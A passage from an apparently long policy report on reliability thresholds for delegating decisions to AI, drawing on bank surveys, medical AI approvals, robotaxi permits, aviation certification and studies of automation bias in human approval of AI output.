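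Another law firm note, Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, suggests that the firms past the pilot stage are mostly fintechs using products made for finance. These products have enough regulatory rules and risk limits built in for firms to trust them with more autonomy on well-defined, repeatable tasks. If so, meeting requirements may help make the extra autonomy possible.

### What firms say holds them back

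The 2024 British survey asked firms how much various things constrained their use of AI. These were the leading answers:

| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% | 62% |
| Resilience, cybersecurity and supplier rules | 12% | 22% | 17% | 51% |
| The FCA's rules on treating customers well | 5% | 21% | 23% | 49% |
| Safety, security and robustness of AI | 19% | 32% | 30% | 81% |
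| Lack of skilled people | 25% | 32% | 24% | 81% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% | 79% |

More firms named the technology and the shortage of skills as constraints than named any rule. Among large constraints alone, data protection ranked second, after skills. But data protection rules are not reliability thresholds, because even a loan agent that never made a mistake would need a lawful basis for reading an applicant's bank statements. Some of the delay that managers blame on regulation therefore comes from rules that aren't about reliability.

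Concern about robustness is harder to classify, because it may reflect the firm's own bar, *f* in the earlier notation, or what the firm expects a supervisor to demand. The Bank of England (2026) heard about both at three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that their risk departments, which check the plans of business teams, were cautious about AI and might be delaying its use. They said possible reasons were that the departments had too few people who understood the technology and that they wanted to be able to show that they fully met supervisors' expectations.

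The second reason is that participants said directly that rules can slow adoption without forbidding anything. They otherwise praised the regulators' approach, and several called Britain's model risk principles pragmatic. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. They were speaking to the regulator at a meeting it had organized, so their praise deserves less weight than their admission that compliance was causing delay. Several also said that traditional validation could not continue in its current form as agents multiplied, because it depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs.

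Firms may also hold back where they expect more scrutiny. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets, which are among the areas where few firms plan to let agents act. A manager at a payments company could reasonably wait for the results of that work. It is equally possible that the manager and the committee are worried about the same dangers, in which case the manager would wait even if the committee had not asked for the work.

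The most common obstacle in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey was the availability and quality of data, which 40% of firms cited, including 49% of traditional institutions and 34% of fintechs. While 40% of respondents said that AI had raised their profits, 43% saw no change, and 76% of large institutions found its value hard to measure. In the earlier model of a bank's decision, a manager who can't show what an agent saves has to assume a small *g*, and will demand a lower error rate before delegating.

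Uncertainty about liability could have a similar effect. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators thought the regulated institution should bear the main responsibility when AI causes harm, but only 18% of financial firms agreed. Firms were more likely to want responsibility settled case by case. A bank that buys an AI loan agent may hope the supplier will share the cost of the agent's errors, but it can't safely count on regulators accepting this, so it has reason to set a stricter reliability threshold.

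The closest measure of delay comes from firms that sell AI to financial institutions. Two thirds of them said full integration took six months or less after purchase. Another 11% reported more than a year, and these suppliers mostly served insurers or sold specialized products in highly regulated fields. These figures make a rule-related delay of several months plausible. But specialized products are also harder to install, and the figures measure the time until institutions start using AI, which may be much shorter than the time until they let it make decisions.

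### Software first, trading later

Comparing tasks within the same firms avoids some of these problems, because the managers and many of the suppliers are the same. In the Cambridge survey, 42% of firms had fully deployed some kind of AI in software development, compared with 29% in fraud detection, 26% in credit risk and underwriting, and 8% in trading and portfolio management. This is partly because almost all of the firms use software, but many do not trade or lend.

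The order does not closely follow how strict the rules are. Full deployment is three times as common in lending as in trading, even though lending is subject to consumer law and, at large banks, to model risk requirements. Banks have used statistical credit scores for decades and know how to check them, so familiarity may matter more than the number of rules. Software has a different advantage, because programmers can test changes and reverse bad ones before customers notice, whereas a bank usually has to accept the loss from a disastrous trade.

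Among the British firms, too, coding agents and office assistants were the most widely deployed types. The lighter requirements for these tools may matter for control. A validator must approve a loan model before use, but nobody can validate every suggestion from a coding agent that way. According to the Cambridge report, the volume and speed of AI-written code are making manual review increasingly ineffective. A bank could therefore keep its loan agent at T2 for years while its programmers gradually stop reading the loan system's code.

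Trading is another test of the role of bank rules. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, lists four institutions that do not let AI decide trades on its own. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs are banks, but Citadel and Bridgewater manage hedge funds, which US guidance on model risk at banks does not cover. Software has placed trades without human approval for decades, so the restriction presumably applies to newer kinds of AI. If the hedge funds are as cautious as the banks, the simplest explanation is that neither group trusts the technology with its money yet. However, four well-known firms are a small sample, and a less cautious fund would have little reason to say so publicly.

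### How far self-reports can identify the cause

The surveys asked managers to rate constraints but did not directly ask what their firms would have done without the rules. A manager can truthfully rate regulation as a large constraint on a project the firm would have abandoned anyway because the agent kept making mistakes. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance says its data, collected at one point in time, cannot establish causes.

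The accuracy of reported autonomy levels depends on how well firms know their own systems. In the 2026 British survey, 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, according to DIGIT, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. A firm that does not monitor its agents can describe the approval its policy requires but may not know whether staff think before giving it.

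Four in five British respondents have agents, so rules have not prevented firms there from using them altogether. Firms cite skills, data and the weakness of the technology as obstacles at least as often as regulation, and some firms outside bank supervision are also cautious, so regulation is not the only thing holding firms back. Judging by the roundtables, thresholds probably cause some delay, mainly because they make risk departments want more evidence. No survey gives a good estimate of how long that delay is.

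A better survey could ask each firm which system is the most autonomous it has tested, when it would have started using that system if a particular rule had not existed, and why it has not. Managers could still exaggerate, but they would have to point to a real system whose test results researchers could check. If the system had failed the firm's own tests, the rule could not have caused the delay.

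The Bank of England and the FCA could also use the survey answers they already have to compare banks bound by Britain's model risk principles with exempt banks of similar size doing similar work. If the bound banks reported less autonomy, that would be much better evidence of delay than anything managers say about their reasons. Only about two firms give AI broad autonomy, so the regulators would have to compare how many banks let agents act within predefined rules, and whether anyone approves those actions first.

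## How medicine, road transport and aviation have admitted autonomous systems

Records from medicine, road transport and aviation provide better evidence about delay than surveys of banks do. They show roughly when engineers first demonstrated that a machine could do a job alone, when someone accepted it as dependable enough, and how quickly people then started using it. The gap between demonstration and acceptance is only an upper limit on the delay a threshold causes, because a machine that works in a demonstration may still fail too often for daily use.

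### An eye exam without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of a patient's retinas and tells a clinic whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. No doctor interprets the photographs, so this is a narrow T4 decision. IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorized in any field of medicine.

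The developers of IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, had discussed two targets with the FDA. The software had to detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the others (its specificity). *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The developers froze the software before the trial. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs it analyzed after four hours of training, while expert photographers took separate, wider images for an independent reading center to grade. Among the 819 patients with complete results, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, but the preset targets and outside graders left little room for bias in its favor.

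The software narrowly met the target for sensitivity, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. Almost identical software had reached 97% on a laboratory set of images. The share of missed cases therefore rose from 3% in the laboratory to about 13% in real clinics, partly because the clinic results were compared with a stricter standard. A regulator who relied on the laboratory result would have expected far fewer misses. The target was still high by human standards. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists examining patients directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases.

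The software also gave no result for 33 patients because their photographs were too poor in quality. Ten of them had the disease, and a clinic that treated "no result" as a negative result would have missed them. The software's other errors have fairly minor consequences. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, where a specialist checks the eye before treating anything, and a patient whom the software wrongly clears should have another exam within a year.

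In medicine, an autonomous system was authorized about two years after a convincing laboratory result. *Artificial intelligence powers digital medicine* describes a 2016 neural network, trained on 128,175 retinal images, that scored 0.97 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The IDx-DR trial finished in 2017, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, and the system was authorized in 2018.

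Adoption was slower. The American Diabetes Association endorsed autonomous AI for the exam in 2020, and US clinics got a billing code for it in 2021. Even so, *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. The need was large, since less than half of people with diabetes have eye exams on schedule. But a clinic has to buy a camera, train staff and fit the exam into a visit, and for the first three years it had no specific way to bill for the result. These practical problems probably delayed the software's use for longer than the FDA did. Fear of lawsuits is not an obvious explanation, because the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

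### A sepsis alarm that needed no approval

Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, made the sepsis tool mentioned earlier. The tool comes with Epic's software and warns staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA never reviewed the tool. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, relying mostly on Epic's own tests.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan checked the warnings from Epic's sepsis tool against 38,455 hospital stays. The tool scored 0.63 on a scale from 0.5 to 1, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Only about one alarm in eight was correct. One cause, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, is that the tool counted an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so in tests it got credit for cases that a doctor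 had already recognized. Epic later revised the tool and advised hospitals to adjust it to their own patients.

Many hospitals' own bar, *f*, was too low to keep out a poor system. This is evidence against relying on institutions' self-interest, and it makes it more likely that a formal threshold like IDx-DR's causes some delay. However, the sepsis tool only gave advice, and a hospital that accepted it so easily might have been stricter about software that started treatment.

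US law encourages this difference. A 2016 statute exempts some software that advises clinicians from medical device rules if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026, and now generally does not enforce those rules on software that offers a doctor a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. It had previously treated such software as a device. Software that analyzes medical images still counts as a device.

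A T4 diagnosis needs a trial and T0 advice may need none, so a developer can often reach hospitals sooner by leaving a doctor formally in charge. This difference slows the formal handover of decisions to AI, but it also means that the software with the least outside checking can spread the fastest.

### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Utah was the first US state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions on its own, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). State and federal laws do not technically allow this. Utah officials waived the requirements for the chatbot's company, Doctronic, and the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

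The pilot began in January 2026 with about 190 common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then the chatbot works alone. If the doctors find no errors in 250 renewals, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.2%. That is reasonable evidence for a routine renewal of a drug the patient already takes. But at that rate, 100,000 renewals could include 1,200 mistakes, and a few could be serious, for example if a patient has developed kidney disease since the last prescription.

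Utah's medical board wants the pilot stopped, but its objection has not stopped it because officials could grant the waiver without the board's consent. A strict professional norm need not cause delay if the profession does not control which systems are admitted. Utah also did not wait for the chatbot to pass a trial like the one for IDx-DR. The pilot therefore shows how quickly a government can remove a medical threshold, but provides little evidence of how long it takes to satisfy one.

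### How robotaxis got onto the road

No US federal agency approves driving software before a company uses it on public roads, although the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate crashes and order recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may operate. California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and to get one a company must certify that it has tested its cars and considers them safe. To carry paying passengers, it also needs approval from the state's utilities commission. Neither agency sets a maximum crash rate. Arizona and Texas have historically required much less.

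The company therefore sets most of the threshold itself. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, judges each new version of its software against its own criteria and explains its reasons in a safety case, a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. This review is a procedure, like a bank's validation of a credit model.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurance industry's research institute, IIHS, gives the main dates. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, and in 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin, on a small scale, in 2024. Google had demonstrated a ride with a blind man alone in the car in Austin in 2015, five years before the public service opened.

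Regulation explains little of those five years. The simplest explanation is that Waymo did not yet trust its cars. Texas expressly allowed driverless cars in 2017, yet Waymo reached Austin after the two California cities. Waymo reached San Francisco later than Phoenix, but San Francisco is also a harder place to drive. On the kinds of road that Waymo uses, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile there as in Phoenix.

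California's rules may have caused some delay later. The DMV approved an expansion across much of the state in 2025, but the utilities commission did not until August 14, 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). By September 2, Waymo was opening rides to the public in San Diego, one of the newly approved areas (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waiting for the second approval could have delayed the San Diego launch by more than seven months, or by much less if Waymo was still preparing. In other areas the permit came before Waymo was ready to use it, and the company said it would not launch everywhere at once.

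By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting every crash regardless of fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
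| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to support a separate claim about deaths. The comparison also leaves out freeways. Its human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

IIHS reached a similar result independently. Its researchers examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, kept those that a person would normally report to the police, and found 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. But they had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles. US law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo's competitors do not publish theirs. A regulator would therefore lack the data to hold every company to a maximum crash rate.

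### How Cruise lost its service

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor. In August 2023 the California utilities commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report about the crash.

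The California suspension started Cruise's collapse, which lost trust and high costs then completed. The suspension applied only in that state, but Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere within two days, including in states whose regulators had not objected. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

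Cruise's record suggests that the permits are a poor test of reliability. Both companies had them, and the permit procedure did not reveal that a Cruise car would keep moving with a person underneath it. The procedure worked much better for withdrawing permission, because the DMV did not have to prove that Cruise's crash rate was too high, which would have been difficult when Cruise did not publish its mileage.

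The Cruise case also helps to explain why a robotaxi company might set itself a strict reliability threshold. In the earlier model of a bank, the damage *L* was $50,000 per error. At Cruise, one badly handled crash contributed to the loss of the entire business, so a company has to consider damage far larger than the victim's compensation. Engineering was probably the main limit on deployment until 2020, because Waymo lacked a car good enough to risk that loss. Since then, permits, money and the work of preparing each city have all affected the pace, and it is hard to tell from the dates how much each mattered.

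### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation's strictest limit comes from a simple division. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of accidents, or four in every 10 million flight hours. The aim was to bring this below one. On the assumption that a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each gets a hundredth of the total:

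10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Despite this limit, airliners have landed automatically on some passenger flights since the 1960s. But those systems follow rules that engineers wrote down, and aviation has never applied the limit to software as it does to hardware. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the usual standards deliberately avoid assigning software a failure probability. Instead, they require stricter development and checking procedures for software whose failure would do more harm.

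Learned software will probably have to satisfy both the procedure and a numerical limit on failures. Pai gives the example of a camera system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a "no entry" sign. Because the pilots are also watching, a failure counts as minor, and the limit for the whole system is a lenient one failure in 1,000 flight hours. Other parts of the system take up some of that allowance, so the sign detector is allowed to miss about one sign in 5,000.

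Suppose the detector gets twelve images of each sign and has to recognize the sign in at least six of them. If its errors were independent, a detector that missed 12% of single images would miss a whole sign about once in 6,100 times, which is within the limit. But twelve images of one sign in the same fog are similar. If the detector fails on all of them whenever it fails on one, it misses 12% of signs, which is 600 times the limit. The result depends almost entirely on how the errors are related, and engineers have to measure that in conditions they may not have thought of.

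The procedure fits learned software badly too. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, gives the example of test coverage. Engineers normally check that their tests exercise every part of a program. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and show almost nothing. Engineers also usually trace each line of code to a written requirement, but nobody can say which requirement a particular weight in a network serves.

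Aviation regulators have started with software that can do little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept no learned components at its two most critical assurance levels, which cover failures that could kill people. The FAA, its US counterpart, began with a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore the recommendation.

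EASA separately classifies AI by its relationship to the people using it. EASA (2026) described four levels to a conference of aviation authorities in September:

| EASA level | What the AI does | Rough equivalent on the T0 to T4 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information with no link to a decision | None |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand a situation or decide | T0 or T1 |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | T2 or T3 |
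| 3 | Operates with little or no human involvement at the time | T4 |

The rules for these levels are late. Under an early EASA timetable given in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, guidance was due in 2022 for Level 2 and in 2024 for Level 3, with final rules for Levels 1 and 2 by 2026. The Level 2 guidance appeared in March 2024. EASA published a draft covering Level 3 in June 2026 and took comments until August (EASA, 2026). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that EASA's first detailed AI specifications, proposed in November 2025, leave out reinforcement learning and generative AI for now, and that a second proposal has to apply the specifications to particular branches of aviation.

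A manufacturer with a suitable system can seek approval from EASA before the rules are final, because the agency already applies its draft guidance to individual projects through special conditions. This route is not yet open for the most critical functions. In 2020 Airbus finished a project in which an airliner used image recognition to taxi, take off and land automatically. About 450 of the roughly 500 test flights only gathered video. The project showed that the technique could work, but it produced far less evidence than a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires.

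EASA initially expected large airliners to fly with a single pilot by 2030 and with none by 2035, partly on the industry's advice. In September it expected near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic". Airlines would save a great deal on pilots, so the reliability threshold is probably delaying some work on autonomous flight. But passengers might refuse to board a plane without pilots even if the rules allowed it, which would also keep the airlines' own standards high.

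A reliability limit can also be too lenient if engineers underestimate how serious a failure would be. Boeing's 737 MAX had ordinary software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds. That set the limit at one in 100,000 flight hours instead of one in a billion. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A bank that underestimates a model's materiality could make a similar mistake.

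### Whether numbers cause longer delays than procedures

The cases do not sort neatly into slow numbers and fast procedures:

| Case | Threshold | Who set it | Time from demonstration to admission | What mostly decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal screening | 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity | The developers and the FDA | About 2 years | A successful trial, then payment and clinic routines |
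| Epic's sepsis tool | The developer's own tests | Epic and each hospital | No clear wait | It came with software that hospitals already had |
| Prescription renewal in Utah | Doctors' review of 250 renewals per drug class | The state and the company | Unclear | A legal waiver |
| Waymo | A safety case and state permits | Mostly Waymo | About 5 years | Engineering |
| Learned software for critical flight functions | Strict development and one failure in a billion hours | EASA and the FAA | More than 6 years so far | No accepted way to prove it safe |

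Numerical thresholds produced both the longest delay and the shortest one that involved a real test, because they differ in how much evidence they require. The retinal trial needed only 198 patients with the disease to estimate sensitivity, since the software was allowed to miss 15% of cases. No fleet could gather enough evidence to test a limit of one in a billion directly.

The robotaxi record suggests that requiring a numerical threshold instead of a procedure would have delayed approval. Suppose California had required proof that driverless cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, who have 0.21 per million miles. By the sample-size rule for AI agents, Waymo would have needed about 14 million driverless miles without a serious crash. Waymo (2023) announced its first million in February 2023, more than two years after the Phoenix service opened, and did not reach 14 million until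 2024. Even that pace depended on carrying the public. Miles with a safety driver could have supplied some of the evidence, but they do not show what happens when nobody can take the wheel.

A reliability threshold that a company can meet only by operating could therefore have delayed robotaxis by years, although the cars turned out to be safer than human drivers. The procedure let Waymo and Cruise gather the evidence after they began operating, at some risk to other road users.

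Numerical thresholds can save time because developers know when they have met them. The IDx-DR team could design a trial around two agreed targets. A developer facing an open-ended review has to guess what will satisfy the reviewers, like the bank managers who wait because they cannot predict an examiner's view. A modest threshold that can be tested on a few hundred cases may therefore be quicker to satisfy than a vague procedure. At a bank, such a threshold would suit a loan model, which validators can run on thousands of past loans, but not an agent that can change access permissions, because the failures that matter would be too rare to measure.

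Five cases cannot establish any of this firmly. They differ in much more than the type of threshold, and all are well known, so the sample favors systems that succeeded or failed dramatically. The table also omits systems that developers abandoned because meeting a threshold looked too expensive.

### How fast a system spreads once it passes

Waymo has expanded quickly since 2023. Its total driverless mileage rose from one million to 271.3 million in about 41 months, doubling roughly every five months. NetChoice, a lobby group for technology companies, says Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as two years earlier. In October 2026 Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). All the miles it has driven are still less than 0.01% of the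 miles Americans drive in a year.

The retinal software passed a clearer test than Waymo did but spread much more slowly. The sepsis tool reached hundreds of hospitals without passing any outside test. The three differ in how much other people had to change to use them. Waymo supplies the car, the software and the support staff, and a passenger only needs an app. A clinic that wants the retinal software has to reorganize part of its work. A hospital that already used Epic's records could add the sepsis tool without buying a new system.

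Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to adopt AI slowly, which fits the clinics best but fits less well where a supplier can add AI to software that an institution already depends on. A loan agent that arrives as an update to a bank's lending system would be more like the sepsis tool. The bank's own validation would then be almost the only check before the agent reached thousands of applicants, so a threshold could have its largest effect there, provided the bank tests the agent itself rather than relying on the supplier's results.

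## Whether human approval keeps the decision with a human

An institution can often use an AI system that is not reliable enough to work alone, as long as a person approves each decision. A bank may let an unproven agent recommend loans if an officer approves them, and a hospital may use some diagnostic software without a trial if a doctor has final authority over the diagnosis. These arrangements slow the handover to AI only if the person who approves a decision also makes it. In experiments, some professionals accept most wrong suggestions and others ignore good ones, so requiring approval guarantees little by itself.

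### What the law asks of the person who approves

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as when the person consents. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid this rule by having an officer click "approve". In a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. An officer's approval therefore does not settle whether the rule applies, which depends on how much the software influences the outcome.

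More recent changes relax the rule. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets firms fully automate most significant decisions, provided they tell the people affected and let them contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting a lender automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a person could have made it. Both shift the safeguard from approval beforehand towards complaints afterwards, but an applicant who doesn't know a refusal was wrong has little reason to complain.

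The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for most credit scoring, including help for overseers to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. The Act does not require anyone to show that overseers catch errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for such a requirement while the Act was still a proposal. It cited the first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car, in 2018. The car had driven itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the crash.

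### When professionals follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews medical experiments on this bias. In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

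The experiment cannot show how large the effect is in practice. The suggestions were wrong much more often than those of real products, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. Rarer errors would harm fewer patients, but they could also make radiologists less watchful.

People can also be too reassured when a system raises no alarm. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Officers overseeing a T3 loan agent also rely on the system to raise an alarm, because it calls them only when it encounters uncertainty or a warning sign.

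Training and visual explanations have not solved the problem. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI reasoned less accurately when a chatbot's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions, cites a randomized study in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from systematically biased advice.

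Oversight worked much better in a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, but that only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. AI assistance improved accuracy more often than it reduced it.

The largest trial Sánchez reviews randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut reading work by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support.

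Sánchez suggests that people benefit from AI when they can easily check its advice. A radiologist can look again at a flagged region, but checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors did improve with AI in a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* describes, whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs, but they did not clearly beat the AI alone.

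A loan officer can quickly check an AI agent's claim about an applicant's salary against the payslip, but the claim that the applicant will probably repay is much harder to check.

### When professionals overrule the system

Judges who use risk scores seem to defer less. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a bail recommendation in some cases but not others. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge had not seen it and 75.5% of the 948 where the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Seeing it did not make the judge more accurate, and always following it would have led to more errors about who would miss a court date or commit a violent crime.

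Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this trial and other studies, mostly from the US, and find that judges often override the tools' recommendations and show little sign of relying on them too much. In one study, the recommendations influenced judges less over time. But most of the tools are simple formulas that predict crime only moderately well, so judges have good reason to overrule them. Judges might defer more to a system that was usually right.

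People can resist a system's advice without catching its errors. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of job or loan applicants. Some decided alone, while others had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality or from one that used both and favored men and Germans.

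The professionals often went against the AI's advice, although most of them would have earned more by following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the professionals' independence did not protect applicants from the AI's bias. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one, and they favored women when deciding alone but men when advised by the biased AI. The loans were small sums in an economic game, so real loan officers might have been more careful.

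### Fewer errors and less control

Suppose a bank officer reviews loan decisions made by an AI agent that is wrong 2% of the time, and catches half of the errors. The bank then switches to an agent that is wrong 0.2% of the time. With only one error in every 500 files, the officer pays less attention and catches just a fifth of them. These numbers are invented, but Hsu and colleagues cite research going back to the 1980s on how people who monitor a competent machine become slow and disengaged.

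If the agent has an error rate *e* and the officer catches a share *c* of the errors, the number that get through in *N* decisions is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

| | First agent | Better agent | Better agent after a faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 decisions | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Share the officer catches | Half | A fifth | A fifth |
| Errors caught | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 1.6 | 16 |

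Customers are much better off with the better agent, but the officer hardly affects the outcome, correcting one decision in 2,500 instead of one in 100. The last column shows what happens if an update makes the better agent as error-prone as the first. More errors reach customers than with the first agent, because the officer is out of practice at finding them.

The bank also has less reason to pay for the review. At $20 per file, catching an error costs $2,000 with the first agent and $50,000 with the better one, which equals the full damage from an error in the earlier model. A bank that bore only a fifth of that damage would save money by dropping the review or reducing it to a quick formality.

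An officer who wrongly overrules one correct decision in 200 adds about five errors per 1,000 decisions, far more than the 0.4 the officer removes. A regulator who still requires approval to keep people in control needs some way to tell whether they actually are in control.

### Testing approval by its log

Hsu and colleagues would check the approval log for how long officers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, to see whether approval is real. They would also check whether the screen displayed the specific record the agent was about to change. If a file takes five minutes to read and an officer typically approves it in six seconds, the agent is really at T3.

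Rejection rates are harder to interpret. An officer who rejects two proposals in 1,000 could be catching every error made by an agent that is wrong 0.2% of the time, or catching a tenth of the errors made by an agent that is wrong 2% of the time and approving the other 18.

The bank can tell the perfect officer from the careless one by secretly inserting proposals that contain serious mistakes. Software blocks any of these that the officer approves. If the bank planted 50 errors, the perfect officer would catch all of them and the careless one about five. An officer who caught ten would probably have a true catch rate between 10% and 34%, so even this fairly small test would show that the officer misses most errors.

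The test may also improve attention. If the bank plants one error per 100 files, an officer who works with the better agent sees a mistake about every 83 files instead of every 500. But if the planted errors are cruder than real ones, the officer's score will overstate how well they catch real errors.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established which log patterns show careful review, or whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual cases. They also want safeguards against using the results to punish staff. An officer who feared punishment might reject good applicants to be safe.

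In the Wisconsin trial, the judge's decisions matched 75% of recommendations when the judge saw them and 70% when the judge did not, so a high agreement rate alone is not evidence of heavy reliance. As another check, a bank could have officers decide a random sample of files before they see the agent's proposal, and then compare those decisions with the ones they make after seeing it.

### Approval under time pressure in the Iran war

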